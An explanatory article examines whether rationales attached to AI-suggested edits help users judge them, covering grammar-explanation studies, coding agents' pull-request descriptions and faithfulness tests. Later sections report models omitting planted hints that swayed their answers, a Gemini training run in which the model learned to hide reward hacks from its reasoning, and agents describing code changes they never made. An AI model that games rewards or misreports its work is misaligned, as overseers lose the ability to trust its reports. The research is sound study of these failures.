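# Rationales attached to language-model edits: whether they help users judge suggested rewrites

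## What a rationale attached to an edit claims

Many writing and coding programs suggest edits to existing work. In a suggested edit, a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, offers a new version of a sentence, a paragraph or a piece of code, and a person accepts, alters or rejects it. The rationale is the note beside the edit on what changed or why. It can be as brief as "more concise" or "fixes a null check" (a null check tests that a value exists before the program uses it), or it can run to several paragraphs for a large change to a program.

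A rationale saves effort, since reading four words takes less time than comparing two versions of a page. But a good reason may well persuade someone to accept a bad edit, so it matters what the reason justifies and whether the reader can check it.

### Where rationales appear

Edits with rationales are most familiar from grammar checkers. In Grammarly, clicking "Learn more" on a suggestion opens a fuller explanation. QuillBot's correction cards have an info icon that opens a note on the grammar issue, though only for some types of suggestion. Microsoft Word's Editor also flags wordy phrases, and Microsoft's help page on that feature, *Less is more*, lists sample edits in a table whose last column is headed "Why?".

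Document editors go further and store a reason with every change. Tiptap sells a toolkit for building such editors. Its *Justified changes* describes a set-up in which the developer writes one line about what kind of justification the model should give, the model justifies each edit, and the user sees the justification in a tooltip near the Accept and Reject buttons. Anthropic's Word add-in, Claude for Word, can enter its edits as tracked changes. When it works through a reviewer's comments, it edits each passage and replies to the comment to say what it did.

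Coding agents carry out a programming task with little supervision and submit the result as a pull request, a bundle of code changes with a title and description that someone reviews before it joins the project. GitHub's Copilot agent also writes commit messages, the short notes saved with each change (*Overview of Copilot cloud agent*), and rewrites its description as reviewers ask for more changes (*Copilot coding agent keeps pull request titles and bodies up to date*, 2025). A related Copilot feature reviews code, and its comments often include edits that a developer can apply in a few clicks, according to GitHub's documentation. Descriptions matter more here than in prose because the changes are larger. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, call them the primary channel through which reviewers learn what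 an agent has done.

Some tools give no reason for their edits. *PeerPen* (2026) describes an assistant for people who give mental health support to their peers online. The assistant showed the old and proposed wording but did not explain why the new wording might be more supportive, so participants had to work that out by comparing the two.

### The drug sentence

Suppose a draft contains this sentence:

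> The drug may reduce deaths among older patients.

An assistant proposes a replacement:

> The drug reduces deaths among older patients.

The rationale is "More concise and direct".

That is true. The new sentence has seven words and the old one had eight, and it is certainly more direct. But the missing word was a hedge, a word that marks a claim as tentative. One small trial that pointed the right way would be enough to support the original, while the replacement needs evidence that more or less settles the matter. A writer who reads only the rationale learns that the sentence got shorter, and does not learn that the draft now makes a stronger medical claim. (Whether the edit is a mistake depends on the evidence. If several large trials agree, the hedge was timid and the edit is fine.)

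The sentence is invented, but changes like it are common. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five language models single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports and asked for paraphrases, news versions or plain-language versions. Another model judged which version sounded more certain, and it agreed with the consensus of human raters more closely than the average single rater did. Depending on the model, an average of 30% to 49% of rewrites changed the expressed certainty, and most of the models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one case, a radiologist had named a lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, and the paraphrase stated that the disease was the cause. When told to preserve certainty, the models raised and lowered it about equally often, but they still changed it in around 40% of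 the scientific rewrites. The models did not have to give reasons for their rewrites, so the study is relevant to the edit in the example but not to its rationale.

Asking for a smaller edit does not reliably avoid the problem. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had models revise student essays about self-driving cars. In one condition, the models were told to fix surface errors and leave the content alone. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons and that "perhaps" America was not ready. The model's "grammar" edit removed "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

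Word's Editor, for example, recommends cutting the qualifier from "pretty crucial" because "pretty" "weakens the force of the statement". In the drug sentence, "may" is there only to weaken the force of the statement. Microsoft adds that extra words sometimes carry nuance, and that users should then ignore the suggestion.

### Four things a rationale can claim

A rationale can contain claims of four kinds, and they differ in what a reader could check them against.

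| Kind of claim | Example for the drug sentence | Where a reader could check it |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | "Replaced 'may reduce' with 'reduces'" | The two versions of the text |
| Which rule or fact applies | "The trial found fewer deaths in the treated group" | The trial report; for other edits a grammar, a style guide or a test of the code |
| Why the new version is better | "A general reader will find this clearer" | The writer's purpose, audience and evidence |
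| Why the model made the change | "I cut 'may' because you asked for shorter sentences" | Nothing on the page |

Checking what changed requires only the two versions. Gong and colleagues did this for thousands of pull requests with a rough automatic score, which compared the length of the description with the amount of code changed, the file types mentioned with those modified, and the wording with the type of task. They also labelled 974 pull requests by hand. The mismatches included descriptions of changes the agent never made and descriptions that left out significant changes. The rationale "More concise and direct" has the second fault. Nothing in it is false, but it doesn't mention that the edit removed "may", which a reader will notice only by looking at both sentences.

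To check a claim about a rule or a fact, the reader has to consult a source outside the draft. For an experiment with university students, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, had a model write deliberately flawed revision suggestions, one of which relied on a fabricated or misapplied theory with fictitious references. Looking up the references would expose that flaw, but rereading the draft would not.

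Whether a new version is better depends on what the writer is trying to do. Another of the flawed suggestions was to move the central hypothesis of a research proposal behind a long stretch of background. That order might suit some other kind of writing, so a reader can't judge the change just by comparing the two versions, and also needs to know what a proposal is for. Similarly, making the drug sentence more "direct" would help if it were a headline for a settled finding, but is a fault in the abstract of a pilot study.

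The cause of an edit is also distinct from its merit, though the two are easy to confuse. Programmers have long separated "what" from "why" in the notes they attach to their changes, and *What Makes a Good Commit Message?* (2022) starts from the hypothesis that a good message needs both a summary of the change and a justification for it. When a person wrote the change, one "why" usually covers both merit and cause, since the reason they give for thinking the change good is normally also what moved them to make it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* still distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, which the agent takes to favour it and acts on, and from explanatory reasons, which explain an action without necessarily justifying it. With a language model, the merit and the cause can be very different. The directness of "reduces"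 may be a good reason to prefer the word and yet have played no part in producing the edit.

The edit may have come from an instruction to tighten the prose, a pattern learned from confident science journalism, or later training that rewarded decisive answers. Belem and colleagues proposed the last two as hypotheses for the shifts they measured, but could not settle the question. They also tested whether models strengthen claims they already treat as true, and found no meaningful correlation. If researchers running experiments on a model cannot tell what caused an edit, a writer reading a tooltip cannot either. A first-person rationale does not solve this, because the writer can confirm having asked for shorter sentences, but not that this request led the model to remove "may". Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that such texts are not really explanations,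 because they do not accurately reflect the process behind the output, though they can still prompt readers to think critically.

Products tend to blur the difference between why an edit improves the text and why the model made it. Tiptap's sample prompt asks the model for a "brief explanation of why this change improves the text", but the same documentation presents the answer as showing users why a change was made. Microsoft's *Grammarly*, an entry in the company's library of design examples with an image from July 2020, says the writing tool's preview of edits makes clear "why the AI system behaved as it did". A rationale such as "More concise and direct" can cause the same confusion. It literally compares two sentences and, in context, recommends one of them, but a trusting reader may take it as a report of what the model was aiming at.

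### Plausible and faithful

Researchers who study explanations of AI systems distinguish plausible rationales, which convince the reader whether or not they are true, from faithful ones, which accurately describe what led the model to its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the distinction its standard form and pointed out that an explanation can have either property without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that a rationale's plausibility does not depend on whether the model was right.

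If the model edited the drug sentence out of a learned habit of stating findings about drugs in the plain present tense, then the rationale "More concise and direct" is plausible but unfaithful. "Findings about drugs usually appear in the present tense, so I removed 'may'" would be faithful, though no doctor would find it a convincing reason to change a medical claim. It would also be more useful, because readers would be more likely to restore "may", as they should.

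Users cannot tell by reading a rationale closely whether it is faithful to how the model produced the edit. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out.

A rationale can be useful without being faithful, meaning that it reflects how the system reached its answer. In one thought experiment, a system highlights words to explain its answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights than without them, because the sensible-looking ones go with correct answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decided. So a trial in which rationales improve people's decisions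 would be evidence that the rationales are useful, but not that they are faithful.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate and not as accounts of its reasoning, but it also holds that nobody can safely act on an explanation that is unfaithful to that reasoning. This seems too strong for a single edit. If the rationale is "this exceeds the journal's word limit", the writer can count the words and look up the limit, whatever the model's actual basis for the cut. That basis matters when the writer uses one rationale to predict other edits. Someone who believes that the assistant only trims surplus words may accept the next forty changes unread, and some of those may also remove hedges.

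### Better decisions, better writing, satisfaction

Overreliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Accepting fewer suggestions is a poor remedy if it means rejecting good ones too. A careful reader needs discrimination, the ability to accept sound suggestions and reject flawed ones.

In an experiment by Tao and colleagues, students received eight suggestions on their own drafts, four sound and four flawed. Those who only chose which to adopt took 81% of the sound suggestions and 65% of the flawed ones. Those who also had to justify each decision in writing took 86% and 41%. The second group was better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones, but the students wrote the reasons themselves, so the result is not evidence that reasons written by a model would help. If a tool's rationales raised the first group's rates by 14 points each, to 95% and 79%, students would accept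 more suggestions but be no better at telling the two kinds apart.

Besides helping users make better decisions about the edits at hand, a rationale might improve what they later write without help. QuillBot promises this when it describes its explanations as a way to "learn and improve your writing". A rationale might also leave users more satisfied, because they feel informed or feel that the choice was theirs. It can bring one of these benefits without the others. A writer might like the note on the drug sentence, learn from it that "may" is clutter, and publish the stronger claim. Each benefit also needs its own measurement: separate counts of accepted sound and flawed suggestions for decisions, samples of later unaided writing for learning, and a questionnaire for satisfaction.

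## How rationales are generated and how often they misdescribe the edit

A writing tool could have produced the rationale "More concise and direct" in several ways. The model may have rewritten the drug sentence and then explained the change, written the reason first and then edited the sentence to fit it, or produced both in one output. Or a different model may have compared the two versions and supplied the reason. The writer sees the same tooltip in every case, but the method determines whether the rationale could have influenced the edit and affects how often the rationale describes the edit correctly.

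### Edit first or rationale first

Call the original text x, the edit e and the rationale r. A language model writes its output piece by piece, and the probability of each piece depends on the text before it. If the model writes the edit first, the probability that it produces a particular edit and a particular rationale is

> p(e | x) × p(r | x, e)

This is the probability of the edit given the text, multiplied by the probability of the rationale given both the text and the edit. If the model writes the rationale first, the probability is

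> p(r | x) × p(e | x, r)

Within any one probability distribution over edits and rationales, the two products are equal, so the algebra alone reveals nothing about causes. What matters is the text that the model already has in front of it at each step. (A real model also tends to give different edits and different rationales in the two orders, so in practice the choice is between two distributions.)

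A post-hoc rationale is one that the model writes after the edit, so it cannot have caused the edit. It might still describe the cause correctly, but nothing in p(r | x, e) requires that. Writing one means comparing two versions of a sentence and giving a suitable reason for the difference, which a person who knew nothing about the model could also do. The new drug sentence is noticeably shorter than the original, so "More concise and direct" is a likely rationale, whatever led the model to drop "may".

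Writing the rationale first lets it influence the edit, but the influence may be weak or absent. Suppose a model deletes "may" 70% of the time when it writes no reason, and also 70% of the time after writing "More concise and direct". The reason then had no effect. If the figure rises to 90% instead, the reason had some effect, but it still doesn't explain why the model removed that particular word. "The drug may cut older patients' deaths" is also shorter than the original, and it keeps the hedge. Something besides a preference for brevity led the model to delete "may", and the rationale omits it. The model might also have been inclined towards the edit already when it wrote the reason, so that both came from the same habit. Distinguishing these cases requires experiments that change the rationale or the input and then check the edit.

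When a model produces the edit and the rationale in one output, their order determines whether the rationale is post-hoc. If the model fills in a form with the new wording first and the reason second, it is explaining an edit it has already made. Many current models also write a reasoning trace before the answer, which users usually see only as a summary. The trace can influence both the edit and the rationale, but the rationale may still be post-hoc and may omit whatever in the trace led to the edit.

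When a second model writes the rationale, the rationale comes from a different distribution, q(r | x, e), and the second model has no access to the computation that produced the edit. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales, 2026) describes this arrangement at the online tutoring company Preply. One model corrects a learner's spoken sentence. A much smaller model then receives both versions, marks which grammar concepts the learner used rightly or wrongly, and writes a short explanation of each mistake. The smaller model can describe the change and cite a rule of English, but any reason it gave for why the first model made the correction would be a guess. This matters little to a learner who wants to know the rule.

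### Prompts that assume the edit is an improvement

The wording of the request also affects the rationale. Tiptap's sample prompt calls for a "Brief explanation of why this change improves the text", so the model is asked how the change helps but not whether it does.

For the drug sentence, "More concise and direct" and "Uses a confident, active verb" both answer that request well. "This removes the hedge, so check that the evidence supports the stronger claim" doesn't answer it, because it doesn't name an improvement. In the notation above, the model draws its rationale from p(r | x, e, "e is an improvement"), whether or not e is an improvement. A model might add a warning anyway, but the request doesn't encourage one. A developer who uses the toolkit can change the prompt, for instance to "State what this change does to the meaning, and when the original would be better".

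Researchers who study explanations of grammar corrections have built the same assumption into their prompts. *GEE! Grammar Error Explanation with Large Language Models* (Song, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a template in which a word "is deleted/inserted/replaced by Y/relocated because ...", so every answer has to supply a justification. For *EXCGEC*, a collection of Chinese corrections with explanations, Ye, Qin and colleagues (2024) required GPT-4 to explain every edit on a list without changing any of them.

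The assumption is safer in grammar than in style, because the corrections in these datasets came from people who were fixing mistakes, but it still sometimes fails. The teacher who judged 98% of Song and colleagues' Chinese explanations correct also found that in 28% of the data, the edits did not fully correct the original sentences. An explanation can describe an edit accurately and cite the right rule while the edited sentence is still wrong.

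### Explanations of grammar corrections

Grammar correction is the well-studied task most similar to text rewriting. The edits are small, and a teacher can usually judge the explanation against a rule. Style rewrites often have no such rule, so error rates for explaining them are probably higher than those reported below.

Early results were poor. In 2023, Song and colleagues gave GPT-4 one worked example and 30 German sentences written by learners, each paired with its correction. GPT-4 explained only 60.2% of the errors, and only 67.5% of the edits it mentioned were real. One learner had written "Bitte antworten sreiben Sie?", which was corrected to "Bitte antworten und schreiben Sie." GPT-4 reported that "Sie" had moved, although it is the last word of both sentences. GPT-4 had failed to compare two short sentences correctly, which is much easier than knowing what caused an edit. When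 the researchers gave it a handmade list of the edits, it covered 82.4% of them, and 86.2% of the edits it mentioned were real.

They then automated the list. The first step of their pipeline breaks the changes between the two sentences into atomic edits, the smallest changes that a teacher would explain separately. Changing "machen ein termin" to "einen Termin machen" takes three edits, which move "machen" to the end, change the ending of "ein" and capitalize "termin". Moving "with my puppy" to the end of an English sentence is only one edit, since nobody would explain it word by word. For German, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 500 annotated pairs to do this step, and it found 92.3% of the edits in a test set. In the second step, GPT-4 received both sentences and the list of edits, and wrote a description of each edit followed by "because" and a reason.

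Two German teachers judged 93.9% of the resulting explanations fully correct. The 60.2% is the share of errors that GPT-4 explained, so it is better compared with the 92.3% of edits that the first step found than with the 93.9%. GPT-4 skipped 96 of the 2,082 edits on its lists and correctly explained just under 90% of all 2,082.

Of the 94 explanations that were still wrong, 65 misdescribed the edit but gave the right reason for it, and 29 gave a wrong reason. In 31 of the misdescriptions, GPT-4 left out the edited word, writing that "" had been inserted or deleted. A reader can catch that kind of mistake by looking at the text, but a wrong reason is harder for a learner to spot.

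For Chinese, one teacher judged 98.0% of 302 explanations correct. The task was easier because each Chinese pair had about half as many edits, and an ordinary text-comparison program could have found most of them. Some of the explanations judged correct lacked detail. In one, GPT-4 identified the new word as the correct one for "serious" but did not explain why the learner's word, which means "seriousness", was wrong in that position.

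Kaneko and Okazaki (2023), in *Controlled Generation with Prompt Insertion for Natural Language Explanations*, use a more forceful method to keep a model's explanations focused on its corrections. The model first corrects the text. A rule-based program then aligns the two versions and extracts each pair of error and correction. The program inserts the first pair into the model's output, as in "1. disorder → disorders:", and the model has to continue from there. After the model explains that pair, the program inserts the next one, until the list is complete.

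Kaneko and Okazaki compared this method, which they call prompt insertion, with asking for explanations either before or after the correction. Four people scored 200 explanations for coverage (whether they dealt with all the corrections) and validity (whether they were accurate and useful to a learner).

| Model | When it explained | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | After correcting, with inserted edits | 100.0 | 81.5 |
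| ChatGPT | After correcting | 77.5 | 78.0 |
| ChatGPT | Before correcting | 71.5 | 76.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | After correcting, with inserted edits | 100.0 | 86.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | After correcting | 72.0 | 83.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | Before correcting | 69.5 | 83.5 |

Explaining before correcting covered slightly fewer edits with both models, by 6 points for ChatGPT and 2.5 for GPT-3.5. Perfect coverage with insertion is almost automatic, since the program names every edit. Insertion raised validity by only 3 or 3.5 points, so it makes a model address each change but does much less to make its explanations true.

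For the drug sentence, the program would write "1. may reduce → reduces:" and the model would then add the rationale. The program's text alone would help, because it would show the reader that "may" was removed. But the model could still write "more concise and direct", leaving the reader to work out that the medical claim is now stronger.

The order of correcting and explaining mattered much more in Ye, Qin and colleagues' Chinese experiments. They trained two versions of each of three small open models, one to correct first and one to explain first. Each model had 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). Explaining first cut the correction score by about half or more in all three. One of them, a Qwen model, labelled 62% of errors correctly when it corrected first and 23% when it explained first, counting only edits that overlapped with the reference corrections.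 Two separate Qwen models, one to correct and one to explain, did slightly better than a single model doing both. A list of extracted edits again helped a great deal. Given the right corrected sentence, the explaining model labelled 82% of the errors correctly with such a list and 43% without it.

In one of their tests, they replaced the explain-first Qwen model's own explanations with reference explanations, and its correction score rose from 13.7 to 66.4, so the explanation the model read before correcting had a large effect on the correction. But the reference explanations quote the correct wording, so the model could largely copy it. A rationale like "More concise and direct" contains no wording to copy and would probably control the edit much more loosely. The result also comes from small models that had to explain edits before making them, and a stronger model that reasons at length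 before it edits might not have the same problem.

Extracting the edits first also has a drawback. *Explanation based In-Context Demonstrations Retrieval for Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) compares explanations written with and without a list of edits and reports strengths and weaknesses in both. The researchers left out the list because fixing one error can take several edits, and a fixed list limits how the model can group them. Their explanations were meant to help a model correct grammar, not for people to read, but the objection applies even more to rewrites. If an assistant splits a long sentence in two and reorders the clauses, a list of forty small edits may well obscure the overall change, which is what the writer needs to know about.

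Results also vary by language. Maity, Deroy and Sarkar (2024), in *How Ready Are Generative Pre-trained Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 Turbo a single example and had it correct Bengali sentences and explain the corrections. Teachers compared its explanations with those of human experts and judged 35.9% of the model's explanations and 27.3% of its error types wrong. Language accounts for only part of the gap from the German and Chinese results, since GPT-4 Turbo had to make the corrections itself and had no list of edits to work from. *Leveraging Prompt-Tuning for Bengali Grammatical Error Explanation Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that tuned prompts worked better than a single example.

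Newer models are better at naming the type of error, but still not reliable. *FEANEL* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 essays by school pupils, in which teachers had corrected and explained more than 8,600 errors. Models received the essay, the corrected version and the extracted edits, and had to assign each edit to one of 29 types, rate its severity and explain it. Given definitions and an example, OpenAI's o3 agreed with the expert annotators on the type of 76% of errors by elementary pupils and 78% by secondary pupils. English teachers who had not worked on the dataset and had no special training agreed with the annotators on 80% and 77% of a smaller sample, so some of the remaining disagreement is probably about where one category ends and another begins.

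A label and its explanation can also contradict each other. One pupil wrote that a shop's "clothes is very check now", meaning "are very cheap". GPT-4o labelled the edit a verb choice error, then correctly explained that a plural subject needs a plural verb, which is an agreement error. It also called "check" an adjective. A writer who saw only the label would have learned the wrong reason for the edit. With its reasoning mode on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled 71% of the elementary pupils' errors correctly, up from 65% without it, but its explanations came no closer to the teachers' wording.

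In the most recent study, from Preply, Celikik and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge the explanations that three models wrote for learners' mistakes. It accepted 99.1% of those by GPT-5.4 and about 94% to 95% of those by two much smaller models. After people audited the judgements, the rate was about 95% for all three models. About one explanation in twenty was therefore still unacceptable in late 2026, even from GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 had missed most of that model's failures. Preply did not study how teachers or learners perceived the explanations.

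Coverage was the bigger problem for the small model that Preply uses. It found only 56% to 69% of the learners' errors, depending on the test set. An error counted as found only if the model matched the annotators on the exact words, the grammar concept and the verdict, though looser matches may often be good enough for a learner. In *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind*, Šekrst and Kovačić (2026) report that the models they tested made impressive surface corrections, but their explanations often lacked the terminology and subject knowledge that language teaching requires.

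### Descriptions of code changes

Pull requests show how descriptions fare in ordinary use, where nobody hands the model a list of edits. Gong and colleagues examined 23,247 of them, by five coding agents, from public projects on GitHub. Their score, which runs from 0 to 1, weights the three comparisons described earlier:

> s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

Scope here means the length of the description relative to the amount of code changed. File type has the largest weight because it gives the most concrete evidence. For example, a description that mentions new tests is wrong if no test file changed.

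The researchers counted a pull request as strongly mismatched if it scored below 0.61, a threshold they chose by comparing scores with their own judgements of 600 pull requests. By that measure, 406 descriptions (1.7%) were strongly mismatched. The rate was 0.4% for Devin, 0.8% for OpenAI Codex, 0.9% for Claude Code, 4.5% for Cursor and 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. By type of task, the rate was highest for routine maintenance, at 4.0%, and lowest for documentation and tests, at 1.0%.

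The true rate is probably higher than 1.7%. In the hand-checked sample, the score detected only 55% of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of the pull requests it flagged were not clear mismatches. If those proportions held for the whole collection, the rate would be about 2.4%. But the score may miss a larger share of mismatches in the whole collection, because most pull requests there score high, while the sample was spread across high and low scores. The researchers also counted partial mismatches as matches when they calculated these rates.

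They sorted 432 pull requests whose descriptions they had judged partly or wholly mismatched with the changes into eight types. In 45.4%, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made. In 22.0%, it left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it was a placeholder or unfinished. Claims of changes that never happened made up 74% of Copilot's mismatches, while Cursor's most common fault was understating the scope of its changes.

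Some of the false claims may be plans that the agent did not carry out. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the set of changes isn't empty, and to look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) or phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". If an agent writes its rationale before the code, then fails or does something else without revising the rationale, the reviewer reads a statement of intent as a report of finished work. This is easier to fix than an invented change, since the agent could rewrite the rationale at the end.

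Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the strongly mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others. The accepted mismatched ones took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. An unfinished pull request is likely to have a poor description and would be rejected anyway, so the acceptance rates don't show that bad descriptions cause rejection.

Copilot also accounts for much of the gap in acceptance. It produced 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and maintainers accepted only 8 of those 234. Without Copilot, acceptance rates calculated from the published counts are about 62% for mismatched pull requests and a little over 82% for the rest, which reduces the gap from 52 points to about 20. Gong and colleagues found that the association between mismatch and lower acceptance persisted after they controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change,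 but they did not measure whether the code worked.

Other studies from 2026 found more favourable results. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people. The study measured how many words each description shared with the code, and how similar the two were in meaning according to models that represent text and code as lists of numbers. On average, agents' descriptions matched their code slightly better than people's did by every measure. On one scale, the averages were 0.936 for agents and 0.929 for people.

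That finding does not rule out a small number of badly wrong descriptions. Ogenrwot and Businge looked only at merged pull requests, and maintainers had not merged 291 of the 406 that Gong and colleagues flagged. Similarity of this kind is also a weak test of whether a description is accurate. "Adds a null check" and "removes a null check" share nearly all their words and would probably score about the same against either change. When Gong and colleagues tried a small model of this type as a detector, it flagged 60% of all pull requests, and only 8% of those it flagged in the hand-checked sample were clear mismatches. They used a different model from Ogenrwot and Businge, so their result is a reason to treat the finding with caution but does not refute it.

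Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, evaluated commit messages separately from descriptions of whole pull requests. They had a model write a message for each commit from the code alone, then measured how similar the real message was to it. Agents scored 0.72 and people 0.68. GPT-4o also rated the agents' messages higher, though their median was only 4 out of 10, against 2 for people. For whole pull requests, people scored slightly higher, at 0.88 against 0.86 for agents. Pham and Ghaleb conclude that agents describe single steps well but are worse at combining them into an account of the whole.

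Their score for whole pull requests compares the description with the commit messages, not the code, so a false claim that appears in both would raise it. They also cite earlier work that found invented content in about 20% of generated commit messages and 50% of generated code reviews. Those rates are far above 1.7%, likely in part because looking for any invented statement is a stricter test than looking for a description that is wrong overall.

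The stricter test is the relevant one for text rewrites. The rationale "More concise and direct" would pass a check like the one Gong and colleagues used, because it is short like the edit, mentions no part of the document that the model left alone, and suits a request to tighten the prose. To catch the missing hedge, a checker would have to compare the claims in the original and rewritten sentences.

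## Testing whether a rationale predicts what the model does

A rationale can describe an edit correctly and still be wrong about why the model made it. Comparing the two versions of a sentence will not reveal this, but changing the input slightly and running the model again might. The tester checks whether the model does what the rationale would lead a reader to expect. For example, if the model cut "may" from the drug sentence to save a word, it should be about as likely to cut other words the sentence doesn't need. Outsiders can run this test on a commercial product because it requires no access to the model's internals.

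Researchers have mostly run such tests on questions with a fixed set of answers, where it is easy to tell whether the model's answer changed.

### Planting a hint

In the simplest tests, researchers introduce an influence on the model's answer themselves. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after a few solved examples. In one condition, they reordered the options so that the right answer to every example was (A). This made the models more likely to choose (A) on new questions, even when it was wrong. Cues of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks. The models' step-by-step explanations hardly ever mentioned the cue, and justified the wrong answer using the content of the question.

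The method works because the two prompts differ only in the cue. If a model answers B without the cue and A with it, the cue changed the answer, and an explanation that leaves it out is incomplete. Even if an explanation mentions the cue, the rest of it may be wrong. For a writing assistant, the cue could be a note in the prompt that the journal's editor dislikes hedges. If the assistant deletes "may" only when the note is there, but gives "More concise and direct" as its reason, the rationale omits the cause of the deletion.

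Chua and Evans (2025) found that models that write a reasoning trace before answering acknowledged planted cues much more often than ordinary models did, but in another study such models still often left them out. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) used six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When a hint had changed the answer, it appeared in 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces and 39% of DeepSeek R1's. The researchers also trained models in six settings that rewarded them for choosing a hinted wrong answer. The models learned to do so on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the settings they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of their traces.

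Those models are now old, and hint experiments have since become less informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that newer models seldom change their answers in response to planted hints, which leaves few cases to check. When a model ignores every hint, researchers have nothing to score, even if its explanations are otherwise poor. They cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company wrote that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

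### A training run that penalised the mention of shortcuts

Training can also make a model leave out more than it did before. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized the model when its written reasoning showed it taking shortcuts. A shortcut, also called a reward hack, is a way of scoring well without doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests and does nothing else. The model could avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them.

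The model mostly learned not to write about its hacks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, gives figures from this small run, which was not part of any production model. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by about 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

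The reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts at the end of the run, so the penalty had made it less informative but not useless. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A short rationale may be more exposed to this kind of pressure than a reasoning trace, because users see it and can rate it. If a company trained its writing assistant on users' ratings of the rationales, the assistant would probably stop writing "I removed 'may' because confident sentences get better ratings" long before it stopped removing "may". This is an extrapolation, since Google's figures are about reasoning, not notes written for users.

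### Predicting the model's next answer

Mayne and colleagues' own test does not need a planted cue. Their idea is that if an explanation is faithful, someone who has read it should be better at guessing the model's answers to similar inputs. How well an observer can predict those answers is the model's simulatability, and each similar input is a counterfactual, a slightly altered version of the original. The test has four steps:

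1. The model under test receives an input, such as a description of a patient, and gives an answer and an explanation.
2. The researchers choose a counterfactual, such as a patient who differs only in age and blood pressure.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the original input, the answer and the counterfactual, and predicts what the first model will answer this time. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it.
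4. The model under test answers the counterfactual, and the researchers check both predictions.

The researchers then calculate the normalized simulatability gain:

> gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

"With" and "without" refer to the explanation. Suppose predictors are right 80% of the time without it and 86% of the time with it. The gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30, so the explanation removed 30% of the errors they would otherwise have made. The same six-point rise from 60% to 66% would give a gain of only 0.15, because there were twice as many errors to remove. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanation did not help, and a negative number means it made predictions worse. The measure is unstable when few errors are left. If predictors already get 98 out of 100 right, one more correct prediction produces a gain of 0.5.

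The test needs to measure how well observers predict the model's behavior without the explanation as well as with it. An observer who knows that a model diagnosed heart disease in one patient will often guess its diagnosis of a similar patient correctly with no explanation. Some earlier studies measured accuracy only with the explanation, so they could not separate the explanation's contribution from that of the model's answer.

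Counterfactuals also need to be close to the original, or the test begins to measure general knowledge. Mayne and colleagues take an example from earlier work, in which a model's rationale compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea and concludes that the hummingbird is heavier. To predict the model's answer about a pea and a dollar bill, an observer also has to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues therefore used pairs of real records that differed in at most two features. Real records also avoid the impossible patients that a program can create by changing details at random.

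The researchers drew 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets. The models had to make judgments such as whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would soon leave a company, or which pedestrians a car should hit. The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used five models as predictors, including some smaller ones, and a few of the five were also among the 18 tested. They randomized whether a model gave its answer or its explanation first.

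Every model's explanations helped overall, raising the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, a gain of 11% to 37%. Larger Qwen models gave more helpful explanations than smaller ones, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend with size. Gains varied widely by subject, averaging 43% for diabetes and only 6% for the pedestrian dilemmas. For some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations did not help or even lowered accuracy.

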